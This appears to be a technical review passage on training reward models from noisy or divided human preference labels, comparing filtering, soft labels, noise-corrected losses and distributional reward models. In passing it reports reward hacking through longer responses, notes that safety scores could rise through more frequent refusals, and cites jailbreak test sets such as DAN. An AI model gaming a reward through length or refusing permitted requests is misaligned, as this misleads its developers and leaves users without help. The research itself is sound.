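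*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, also found RewardBench useful but not always predictive. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting each ranking error by how much it would harm training. This measure usually predicted policy quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

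### Disagreement among AI judges

The choice of judge still matters when language models replace human annotators and all follow the same written rubrics. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with each of five AI judges, keeping the rubrics fixed. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the most and least effective judges was therefore about as large as the gain from training with the least effective one.

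A similar range on science questions, from 34.5% to 40.6%, is less reliable. When Liu and colleagues re-tested one policy per judge with the answer choices in ten different orders, the range narrowed to 36.1–38.4%.

Judges disagreed even about explicit requirements. One rubric required responses to state clearly that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. GPT-4o mini gave 4.99 out of 5 to a response arguing that overriding the refusal could be justified, while a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. The high rating contradicts the rubric, so by that standard it is label noise rather than a difference in taste.

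The disagreement was also systematic. Across 25,600 training responses, the two judges' ratings differed by more than a set threshold on about 25%, and GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. A judge that added the same amount to every rating would do no harm, because GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt. But ratings stop at 5, so a judge that gives 4.99 to a response that breaks the rubric can give a correct one at most 0.01 more. Averaging two judges' ratings didn't solve the problem. A policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the only judge scored 0.296, one trained with only DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.338, and one trained on the average of their ratings scored 0.307.

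The result of an evaluation can also depend on the choice of judge. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to score the policies, then had GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different model family, score the same saved responses. Under GPT-4o mini, the policy trained with GPT-4o scored 33.5 on a 100-point scale and the one trained with Qwen3-235B scored 31.0. Under GLM-5.3-Flash, they scored 28.5 and 29.0. Changing the judge removed the first policy's 2.5-point lead, though the difference under GLM-5.3-Flash is too small to show which policy is better.

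## Filtering labels and correcting the loss

Developers who want to keep one score per response can still change which labels the reward model learns from, or how the loss treats those labels. Most of these methods assume that every pair has a right answer and that dissenting labels are mistakes. Several have improved generated text in experiments where researchers deliberately added mistakes to the labels. If the dissenting labels reflect real preferences, these methods usually make the reward model more one-sided.

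### Majority votes and disputed pairs

Taking a majority vote means assuming that annotators make independent mistakes and are right more often than wrong. Some developers also remove the pairs that annotators dispute, as the HelpSteer2 project did in its public release. This means assuming that a reward model would learn little from those pairs.

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, each with a detailed and a brief summary, suppose each annotator has a 20% chance of choosing the brief one. The table shows how many labels for the brief summary remain under each of three policies, and the reward gap that minimizes the loss on the remaining labels.

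| Labels used for training | Pairs kept | Labels for the brief summary | Best gap in favour of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's label per pair | 100% | 20% | 1.39 |
| Majority of three annotators | 100% | 10% | 2.15 |
| Only pairs on which all three agree | 52% | 1.5% | 4.16 |

Removing disputed pairs works well if the labels favoring brevity are mistakes, because it eliminates almost all of the noise while discarding about half of the data. But if a fifth of people really like brevity, the remaining labels make it look as if hardly anyone does. Keeping only pairs on which all n annotators agree raises the odds of the vote to the power n, which multiplies the best-fitting gap between the two scores by n. When a developer trains a policy on these scores, tripling the gap has the same effect as dividing β, the weight of the KL penalty, by three.

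Merging labels is also an inefficient way to reduce random error. In this example, right labels outnumber wrong ones by 60 percentage points with one annotator and by 79 points after a vote of three. The number of labels needed to overcome noise falls with the square of that margin, so a merged label is worth about 1.7 single labels but uses three. A developer with plenty of unlabelled pairs would learn more by giving each annotator a different pair. Majority votes make more sense for test sets, or when pairs are scarce.

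Removing disputed pairs shrinks the training set and can also make the reward model less accurate. In the earlier comparison of training sets with different agreement levels, a mixture produced a more accurate reward model than the highest-agreement pairs did.

A developer could instead estimate how divided people are on each pair, but this takes many more labels. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated that estimating the split within ten percentage points at 95% confidence takes labels from 97 annotators per pair if the split is even, and from 81 if it is 70–30.

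### Filtering by confidence

Another kind of filter needs fewer resources. It uses a reward model to estimate how clear each comparison is, then drops the close ones. The assumption is that annotators make most of their mistakes when two responses are similar in quality.

Gao and colleagues tested filtering in their experiments with reversed labels. They defined confidence in a comparison as the logistic function of the difference between the two gold scores, so 0.5 means a tie. They then trained policies only on pairs whose confidence was above a chosen threshold, without replacing the removed pairs. Each increase of 0.1 in the threshold removed almost 20% of the data.

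The results depended on the kind of noise:

- With stochastic and Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.8 improved the win rate significantly at every noise rate and on both tasks, even though it removed more than half of the pairs.
- With random noise, filtering didn't help at any threshold.
- A threshold of 0.99 made the policies worse with every kind of noise, because too little data remained.

The difference arises because stochastic noise mislabels close pairs most often. In the summarisation runs with 20% stochastic noise, the chance of a wrong label was about 50% for a nearly tied pair, 18% for a pair with a confidence of 0.8, and 4% for one with 0.95. Dropping the close pairs therefore lowered the noise rate. Under random noise, every pair had the same 20% chance, so the filter discarded the same share of right and wrong labels.

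Gao and colleagues also tried to limit how closely the policy fits its training data. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help. More dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each training step, significantly lowered the win rate. Neither method distinguishes wrong labels from correct ones, so both also keep the policy from learning as much from the correct labels.

This evidence for filtering comes from a best case, because the gold reward model that supplied the confidence estimates also defined the right labels and scored the results. A developer has no such model and must estimate confidence from the noisy labels.

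Lin and colleagues tried this more realistic version. They trained an initial reward model on all the data, used it to measure the reward gap in each pair, and discarded the pairs with the smallest gaps. They checked the gaps by having GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. They report that filtering improved the text generated by three open language models, as judged by GPT-4.

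Their theoretical argument is less convincing than this result. They compare the loss on a single label with the loss a developer would get from the full vote. If a share p of people prefer the labelled response and its reward gap is g, the two losses differ by

(1 − p) × g

Lin and colleagues average the squares of the two factors separately, which treats them as unrelated, and conclude that clearer pairs bring the losses closer together. But they also assume that p is the logistic function of g, so the factors are related. The difference between the losses is then zero for a tied pair, largest for a vote of about 78–22, and small again for a nearly unanimous one, so by this measure the most evenly split pairs are not the ones to remove.

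A filter that measures confidence by the gap between two responses' rewards would keep many pairs on which people disagree, along with the preference of whoever happened to label them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models give these divided pairs about the same gaps as agreed ones. If confidence instead matched the share of people who prefer a response, a threshold of 0.8 would remove every pair on which more than a fifth of people dissent, and the model would not be trained directly on those questions.

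### Soft labels and label smoothing

Instead of discarding a doubtful label, a developer can give both responses some credit. A soft label is a target probability q that one response is better, and the loss becomes

loss = −q log σ(g) − (1 − q) log σ(−g)

where σ is the logistic function and g is the reward gap in favour of that response. The loss is lowest at a gap of log [q / (1 − q)]. If the developer has many votes on a pair and sets q to the vote share, an 80–20 vote gives a gap of 1.39. This is the same target as training on each vote separately.

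Soft labels treat dissent the same way whether or not it is a mistake. They keep the gap finite, so the minority's choices continue to count against the majority's. If the 20% are errors, soft labels don't correct them, and the gap remains smaller than it should be.

Label smoothing uses the same formula but does not require vote counts. The developer picks a small number α and sets q to 1 − α for the labelled response in every pair. With α = 0.1, the best gap for a unanimous vote is 2.20 instead of unlimited. For the 1,000 summary pairs, 80% of the labels set the target for detail to 0.9 and 20% set it to 0.1, so the average target is 0.74 and the best gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Smoothing narrows every gap without changing which response scores higher, and it treats divided and unanimous pairs alike.

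Narrower gaps can still improve what a reward model learns. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the 10% of HH-RLHF pairs with the clearest preferences. The training loss quickly fell towards zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. They attribute this to the model learning superficial patterns. Soft labels stopped the training loss from reaching zero and improved performance on held-out pairs.

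### Using the strength of a preference

Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response, and several projects have changed the loss to use this information. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compare three such changes:

- **Margins.** For its Llama 2 models, Meta tried subtracting a margin m from the reward gap, giving a loss of −log σ(g − m). The margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".
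- **Scaling.** The HelpSteer2 project multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, giving −m log σ(g), with m from 1 to 3.
- **Soft labels by strength.** The developer sets q to 0.95 for the strongest preferences and 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the weaker ones.

All three assume that the strength of a preference indicates something real about the responses, such as how much better one is. Their effects are very different when a majority slightly prefers one response and a minority strongly prefers the other. Suppose 80% of annotators find B slightly better and 20% find A significantly better. The table shows the best gap in favour of B for each.

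| Loss | Best gap in favour of B |
|---|---|
| Standard | 1.39 |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | 2.11 |
| Scaling by 1 and 3 | 0.29 |
| Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.45 |

Margins widen the reward gap in favour of the majority, even though the minority has the stronger preference. Under the logistic loss, the gradient from a single label has a maximum size, and the minority's labels are already close to it without a margin. The margin therefore mostly strengthens the majority's labels. If both sides had only a slight preference, the gap would be 2.15, so the minority's stronger preference lowers it by only 0.04.

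Scaling removes that limit. The minority's labels count three times as much, so a group of more than 25% with strong preferences would outweigh everyone else. This gives more influence to people with a lot at stake, but also to annotators who always use the ends of the scale. A developer who chooses among these losses therefore decides how much influence a minority with strong preferences should have, and the data don't determine which numbers to use.

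### Correcting for a known error rate

A more ambitious approach estimates how often labels are wrong and adjusts the loss to cancel the errors. Let ℓ(g) = −log σ(g) be the usual loss when the labelled response scores g points above the other. If each label is wrong with the same known probability ε, below one half, the corrected loss is

corrected loss(g) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(g) − ε ℓ(−g)] / (1 − 2ε)

Let h be the gap in favour of the response that is truly better. A right label gives the loss at h and a wrong one gives the loss at −h, so the expected corrected loss is

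{(1 − ε) [(1 − ε) ℓ(h) − ε ℓ(−h)] + ε [(1 − ε) ℓ(−h) − ε ℓ(h)]} / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(h) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(h)

The terms with ℓ(−h) cancel, leaving the loss on the correct label. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that on average, noisy labels give the same result as correct ones. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for labels on single responses, which allows different probabilities for wrongly approving a bad response and wrongly rejecting a good one.

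With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is about 1.33 times the loss on the given label minus 0.33 times the loss on the opposite label. This negative weight on the opposite label makes the reward model more certain, whereas label smoothing makes it less certain by giving that label a small positive weight.

#### An 80–20 vote

The correction turns a vote share p into (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2, an 80–20 vote becomes 100–0. If the 20% were mistakes, the reward model learns the same ranking it would have learned from correct labels.

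If the 20% disagree because their tastes differ, the correction erases their preferences. The reward gap then has no limit, whereas soft labels would hold it at 1.39. The damage to the generated text can be greater when the vote is closer. For a 55–45 split in taste, the same correction raises the majority's share to 58%. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes both responses equally often, the best policy then writes the majority's response 97% of the time, compared with 88% without the correction.

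Many real votes will contain both errors and differences in taste. Suppose 90% of people prefer B and 10% prefer A, but 12.5% of all labels are errors. The observed vote is again 80–20. Correcting for an error rate of 0.125 recovers the 90–10 split and a finite reward gap of 2.20, while correcting for 0.2 removes the minority. The developer needs to know the error rate alone, which agreement rates don't provide because sincere dissent lowers them too.

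#### Practical limits

The correction is right on average but unstable on individual labels. With ε = 0.2, if the response labelled as better scores 3 points above the other, the corrected loss is about −0.95, and it keeps falling as the gap widens. A large network that can memorise its training labels could lower the loss without end, so developers have to stop training early or limit the scores. The correction also can't recover information lost to label errors, so at an error rate of 20% a developer still needs almost three times as many labels as with clean data.

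The correction adds little when annotators err equally often on every pair, because ordinary training already ranks responses correctly once it has enough labels and a sufficiently flexible reward model. In that case the correction only widens the gaps between their scores, which lowering β would also do. It is more useful when annotators make many mistakes on some kinds of response and few on others, but the developer then has to estimate a separate error rate for each kind.

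### Estimating reliability with several reward models

One way to find unreliable labels is to check whether trained reward models reproduce them. In *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different random order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the score of the response the annotator preferred minus the score of the one the annotator rejected, averaged across the ten models. A negative value means that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they were trained on that label.

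About 25% of the pairs had negative strength. In one pair with a high strength of 9.16, the user asked for a singer's home address, and the annotator preferred a refusal to a response that gave an address. In another pair, with a strength close to zero, the user asked for help with a running routine, and both responses asked what the user had in mind.

To check the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a held-out set. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength. They also trained separate reward models on tenths of the training data, sorted by strength. Models trained on the weakest 20% did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels of the weakest 20% made those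 pairs useful for training.

They then used the estimates to build improved reward models. They reversed the suspect labels for some models, smoothed them for one, and for most also added a margin equal to the estimated strength. When they trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty, the policy drifted from its starting point at a steady rate with the reversed or smoothed labels, but with the standard model the drift sped up and fluctuated late in training. GPT-4 judged that all the new methods clearly improved responses to harmful prompts, but the improvement on 100 ordinary requests was less pronounced.

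These results show that the ensemble can identify labels that a strong language model would reject. It is less clear whether those labels are wrong. HH-RLHF mixes two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, which Wang and colleagues suggest may conflict. A label that looks wrong by one standard may be right by the other. The larger gains on harmful prompts are consistent with the procedure having mostly reversed labels that favoured compliance.

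The ten models also learned from the same labels, so any habit the annotators shared would influence all of them. In the example of 1,000 summary pairs, all ten models would learn that annotators usually prefer detail. The 200 labels for brevity would then have negative strength, and reversing them would produce 1,000 labels for detail. Reversing a minority's labels harms it more than removing them, because the reversed labels count as support for the majority's preference.

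### Error rates that differ between responses

Two methods from 2026 are designed to find label errors that are more common for some responses than others. Both learn from labels on single responses, such as "safe" or "unsafe", rather than preference pairs.

#### Matching labels with optimal transport

SelectiveRM, the noise-resistant method that Pan and colleagues proposed in their work on optimal transport, assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar responses. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Here it matches the labels in the dataset with the reward model's predictions. The cost of a match is

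cost = distance between the meanings of the two texts + difference between the label and the prediction

SelectiveRM gives a match a low penalty when the texts are similar and the label fits the prediction. Matching every label would include the wrong ones, so the method matches only a chosen fraction of the labels at each training step, ideally one minus the noise rate, and learns nothing from the rest. With 20% noise, it would leave out the 20% of labels that fit worst with similar examples.

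Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on three datasets after reversing some of the labels. The mean squared error of the predicted scores fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The safety gains in generated text, described earlier, were modest, and SelectiveRM beat the next-best method by only 0.005 to 0.013.

SelectiveRM needs an estimate of the noise rate, but the tools that estimate it can't distinguish noise from other kinds of dissent. Pan and colleagues used an automatic label checker, which flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If the last figure were used as the noise rate, SelectiveRM would discard almost half of SHP. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when errors follow a consistent pattern that resembles correct labels. For example, if annotators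 nearly always approve long responses with invented details, the rare correct labels will be the ones that contradict the labels on similar responses. Labels that reflect a minority taste are likely to be discarded for the same reason, unless that taste is common for some recognisable kind of text.

#### Learning error rates from trusted labels

CleanRM, from an overlapping team, uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate the errors in a much larger set. The developer might get them from experts or by having several people check the same responses. The method has two stages:

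1. A small network predicts two error rates for each response, one for wrongly rejecting it and one for wrongly approving it. Training adjusts these rates until the noisy labels, after correction, match the pattern of trusted labels on similar responses.
2. The reward model then learns from the noisy labels with the corrected loss, using each response's own error rates.

In the experiments, 5% of the training labels were trusted. The researchers reversed some of the other labels, with a different probability for each response. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

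| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using separate error rates accounted for about 46% of the improvement on HelpSteer, 60% on UltraFeedback and 75% on PKU-SafeRLHF. This is consistent with the argument that a uniform correction helps less. On UltraFeedback, the results stopped improving once the method had about 60% of the trusted labels, or 3% of the training data.

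Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train two policies. The table shows how safe the policies' responses were on three sets of test prompts (higher is better). TrainRef is the strongest older method that uses trusted labels.

| Policy and test | Standard loss | SelectiveRM | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-8B, FFT | 0.287 | 0.432 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
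| Qwen3-8B, DAN | 0.595 | 0.661 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.648 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, FFT | 0.399 | 0.544 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, DAN | 0.463 | 0.531 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

These are the largest measured gains in generated text from any of the recent repairs, but their size depends heavily on the set-up. SelectiveRM raised safety scores by 0.062 to 0.145 here, several times as much as in its own earlier test with other policies. The main comparison also lacks a reward model trained only on the trusted labels and one trained on the full dataset before any labels were reversed. Without these baselines, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from correcting for the noisy labels, or how much of the damage from those labels remained. As in the earlier test, a policy could also have raised these scores by refusing more often.

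The simulated errors also hide the most difficult question, whose labels to trust. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two appropriate responses, one offering practical help and the other empathy and reassurance. They treat the practical one as the true preference and count annotators who choose the empathetic one as a source of noise, though many people would call this a difference in taste. If the people who supplied the trusted labels valued practical help, CleanRM would learn to correct labels that favor the empathetic response.

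The theory allows trusted labels to disagree about similar responses, which could also protect a minority. If a representative panel supplied the labels and split 80–20, training with the corrected loss would in principle move the reward model's predictions toward that split rather than toward unanimity. Pan and colleagues didn't test this, and a small set of trusted labels may not reveal a minority's preferences on each kind of request.

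### Learning what the grades mean

Afsharrad and colleagues address a different weakness, the arbitrary numbers in losses that use preference strength. Their ordinal method learns from the data how large a reward gap corresponds to each grade. It places thresholds along the range of possible gaps, and the chance that an annotator gives a particular grade is

P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − g) − σ(lower threshold − g)

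Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 for favouring B, and -0.5, -1.5 and -3 for favouring A. If B scores 1 point more than A, the model predicts a 20% chance that an annotator calls a tie, 24% that they find B slightly better, 26% that they find it better, 12% that they find it significantly better, and 18% that they prefer A. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together to make the observed grades as likely as possible. It also needs a penalty on large thresholds, because otherwise it could keep lowering the loss by increasing the thresholds and reward scores together.

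Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3, and tested them on two benchmarks. The best version of their method, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, had a higher average than margins, scaling and soft labels in seven of the 12 comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B and HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for margins, the best of the older methods. With Zephyr 7B and the same data, it scored 76.8%, compared with 80.7% for soft labels.

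The method is better than the older reward models at predicting how strongly people prefer a response. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one grade for 72.5%. When Afsharrad and colleagues added thresholds to the older models after training, none came within one grade on more than 48.7% of pairs.

They also report that when their reward model ranked two responses wrongly, the average gap between the scores was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for a standard model. This comparison may exaggerate the difference. The thresholds set the scale of the scores, and the penalty keeps the thresholds small, so a one-point gap doesn't mean the same in both models. The number of errors is easier to compare, and it fell from 433 to 282.

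The ordinal method tolerates some kinds of noise well. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one grade, the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. Replacing 25% of labels with random grades also made little difference. The researchers didn't train policies with these reward models, so the effect on generated text is unknown.

Like the other methods, this one assumes that all annotators respond to a single reward gap, with random variation around it. If half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the best-fitting gap is zero. With the thresholds above, the model would predict that 24% of annotators call a tie and only 5% strongly prefer each response. Adjusting the thresholds can account for how annotators use the grades overall, but not for a pair on which two groups have opposite preferences.

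## Reward models that represent disagreement

A reward model can represent disagreement instead of reducing it to a single score. It can predict a spread of scores for each response, which shows how contested the response is but not who likes it. Or it can predict separate scores for different people or groups, which requires some information about the person asking. There is much more evidence that these approaches capture disagreement than that they produce text that suits people who disagree.

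### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible scores for a response and how likely each one is. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions. The mean-and-variance model predicts a normal distribution, with a mean μ for the average opinion of the response and a standard deviation σ for how much opinions vary. The categorical model predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced scores.

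During training, the model compares a random draw from each response's distribution. In the mean-and-variance version, the chance that B's draw is higher than A's is

P(B preferred to A) = Φ((μ(B) − μ(A)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. The loss has the same form as in the Bradley-Terry model, with this probability in place of the logistic one. The categorical version adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which B's score is higher, and counts ties as half.

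In the example of the two beach summaries, 80% of annotators chose B. If both summaries start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts a 50% chance for B. Most labels favour B, so training raises B's mean and lowers A's. Once B's mean is higher, each label for B also narrows the distributions, because less overlap makes B more likely to be chosen, while each label for A widens them, because a choice of A is more likely when opinions vary. The loss is lowest when the predicted chance reaches 80%, which happens when the difference in means is 0.84 times the denominator.

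Many combinations meet that condition. The means could differ by 1.19 with both standard deviations at 1, or by 0.12 with both at 0.1. A categorical model with scores of 1, 2 and 3 could give A a 2 every time and B a 3 with 80% probability and a 1 otherwise. It would fit the vote equally well if it gave B a 2 every time and A a 1 with 80% probability and a 3 otherwise, so the vote on one pair isn't enough to tell which summary divides people.

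Comparisons with other responses can reveal how contested a response is. Suppose a response's score has a mean of 0, and two rivals have fixed scores of −1 and 1. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the response beats the weaker rival 98% of the time and the stronger one 2% of the time. If it is 3, the response beats the weaker rival only 63% of the time, but beats the stronger one 37% of the time. A response that often beats strong rivals and often loses to weak ones is likely to be contested. In practice, the reward model has to learn such patterns from similar texts.

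A wide spread can also come from labeling mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both random errors and differences in taste as hidden context, so σ doesn't distinguish wrong labels from divided preferences.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF, with its mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They measured how much of the variation in scores the text explains:

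r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 with only helpfulness labels, 0.77 with only harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. For the categorical model, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the two kinds of labels lowered r² for both models, so a developer could use r² to look for hidden context. But the mean-and-variance model scored 0.53 with mixed labels, while the categorical model scored the same with harmlessness labels alone, so r² is useful only for comparing datasets with the same kind of model.

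They then tried ranking responses more cautiously, by the 1st percentile of each distribution instead of its mean. In a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is μ − 2.33σ. A harmful answer to a trick prompt may score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, which gives it a wide spread and a low 1st percentile.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Scores the more helpful answer higher on ordinary requests |
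|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking. When responses were ranked by mean score, both versions preferred harmful answers more often than the single-score model did. Even with the cautious ranking, the best version preferred them well above the 3.7% rate of a model trained only on harmlessness labels, so a developer who knows which standard each annotator used should keep that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored existing pairs of responses and did not train a policy, so the experiment doesn't show how often a chatbot would have given harmful answers.

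### Detecting divided pairs

Single-score models could not identify the pairs on which MultiPref and HelpSteer2 annotators strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues therefore built distributional models that also learn from the strength of each preference. Their mean-and-variance model divides the difference between two scores into ranges. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction means a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference, and anything larger a significant preference. Training fits the predicted share of annotators in each range to the actual share.

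The model also accounts for the same person judging both responses. Two nearly identical poems might each divide readers, but anyone who loves one will probably love the other, so most people would call the pair a tie. If the model treated the two scores as independent, it would predict strong preferences in both directions. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the scores are more closely correlated when more annotators call the pair a tie.

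For HelpSteer2, which has numerical grades, they also trained a classifier to predict how many annotators would give each grade. It labels a response as divisive if it predicts many grades at both ends of the scale. The table shows how well the models detect strongly divided pairs (AUROC, where 0.5 is random guessing) and how accurately they predict annotators' choices.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
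|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| New mean-and-variance model | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Grade classifier | not tested | 0.648 | not tested | 65.9% |

The best distributional model for each dataset improved AUROC by about 0.16 over single scores. On MultiPref, the new mean-and-variance model achieved this gain without losing accuracy. The earlier mean-and-variance model, which ignores ties and preference strength, predicted preferences little better than chance.

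Detection of divided pairs is still weak. About 12% of the HelpSteer2 test pairs were strongly divided. If a developer flagged the 20% of pairs that the classifier ranked as most divisive, roughly 21% of the flagged pairs would be strongly divided, assuming that scores for divided and other pairs are normally distributed with equal spread. Flagging could help developers choose pairs for extra annotation, but removing all flagged pairs would mostly discard pairs that are not strongly divided. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove divided pairs or handle them separately in policy training, but they did not train a policy to test this.

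### When pairs don't determine the spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that even unlimited comparisons leave part of a mean-and-variance model undetermined. P(B preferred to A) stays the same if you add the same number to every mean. It also stays the same if you multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, because that number cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction in the formula. For example, means of 0 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 fit the labels exactly as well as means of 0 and 10 with standard deviations of 10.

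This doesn't affect the order of responses to a single prompt, even when a developer ranks them by a low percentile. It matters when someone compares the spread across prompts to find the most divisive ones. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the labels by themselves would permit a different scale for each prompt. A standard deviation of 2 for a response about necklaces and 1 for a response about abortion would not mean that the necklaces were more controversial. (The fixed ranges in the model by Zhang and colleagues do set a scale, but only because their annotators recorded how strong each preference was.)

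Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by adding two coarse quality labels, or anchors, to individual responses. One label records whether the response is above a low threshold τ₁, and the other whether it is above a high threshold τ₂. Together they sort responses into bad, normal and good. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances that a response passes each threshold, and z₁ and z₂ are the matching values of the inverse of Φ, then

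σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose a score below −1 means a response is bad, a score above 1 means it is good, and anything in between means it is normal. If 90% of judgements put a response above −1 and 10% put it above 1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.8. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is 3.9. Most people consider the first response normal, while 40% consider the second good, 40% consider it bad and only 20% consider it normal.

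In the experiments, Fang and colleagues scored responses with a Skywork reward model or with DeepSeek language models acting as judges, then cut the scores at fixed percentiles to produce quality labels. Using models instead of people weakens the link with human disagreement, because a scorer that always gives a response the same label provides no information about how much people's opinions of it vary. The model's spread may then partly measure how hard the scorer's label is to predict from the text.

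The extra labels also contain a strong scorer's quality judgments, which could improve accuracy even if the variance did not help. The results fit this explanation. With a 3-billion-parameter mean-and-variance model trained on MultiPref, adding labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to 80.4%. A standard model trained on vote shares scored 71.7%. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the model with the added labels scored 58.2%, slightly below the standard model's 59.3%. Fang and colleagues did not compare it with a standard model that was also trained on the quality labels.

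They tested the effect on generated text by training a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO and scoring its responses with a gold reward model. Scores stayed high with the anchored reward models but soon fell with the ordinary mean-and-variance model and with a standard model trained on majority labels. The anchored models were also better at choosing the best of several responses, and ranking by a low percentile improved the choice further. These results suggest that the method reduces overoptimisation. Because one gold reward model judged every response, the test doesn't show that the policy served people with different tastes better.

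### Ordinal and diffusion models

A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't show that some people love a response and others hate it while almost nobody is indifferent. Such splits are common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 24% of responses in HelpSteer2 received both low and high helpfulness ratings. Two reward models from 2026 can represent more than one peak.

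*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) asks a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and uses the probabilities it gives to the nine digits as the rating distribution. Training requires only preference pairs, and the loss makes the preferred response more likely to receive the higher rating. Optional labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" steer ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. With the same 32-billion-parameter base model, training with this loss gave accuracy 1.1 to 2.1 points higher than training with the Bradley-Terry loss across several benchmarks.

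The paper argues that two-peaked ratings could capture disagreement among annotators, but its main tests measure accuracy and calibration. With one label per pair, the loss keeps pushing the preferred response's ratings towards 9 and the rejected one's towards 1. As with other categorical models, a divided vote alone can't determine which response should have the wide distribution.

The diffusion model produces a score by refining random noise in ten steps, using a frozen language model's representation of the response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form any number of clusters. The main version was trained on 569,000 examples with numerical ratings on up to 19 qualities. It averaged 66.2 across six benchmark scores, compared with 62.3 for a single-score model trained on the same data and 64.1 for a model that predicts fixed percentiles.

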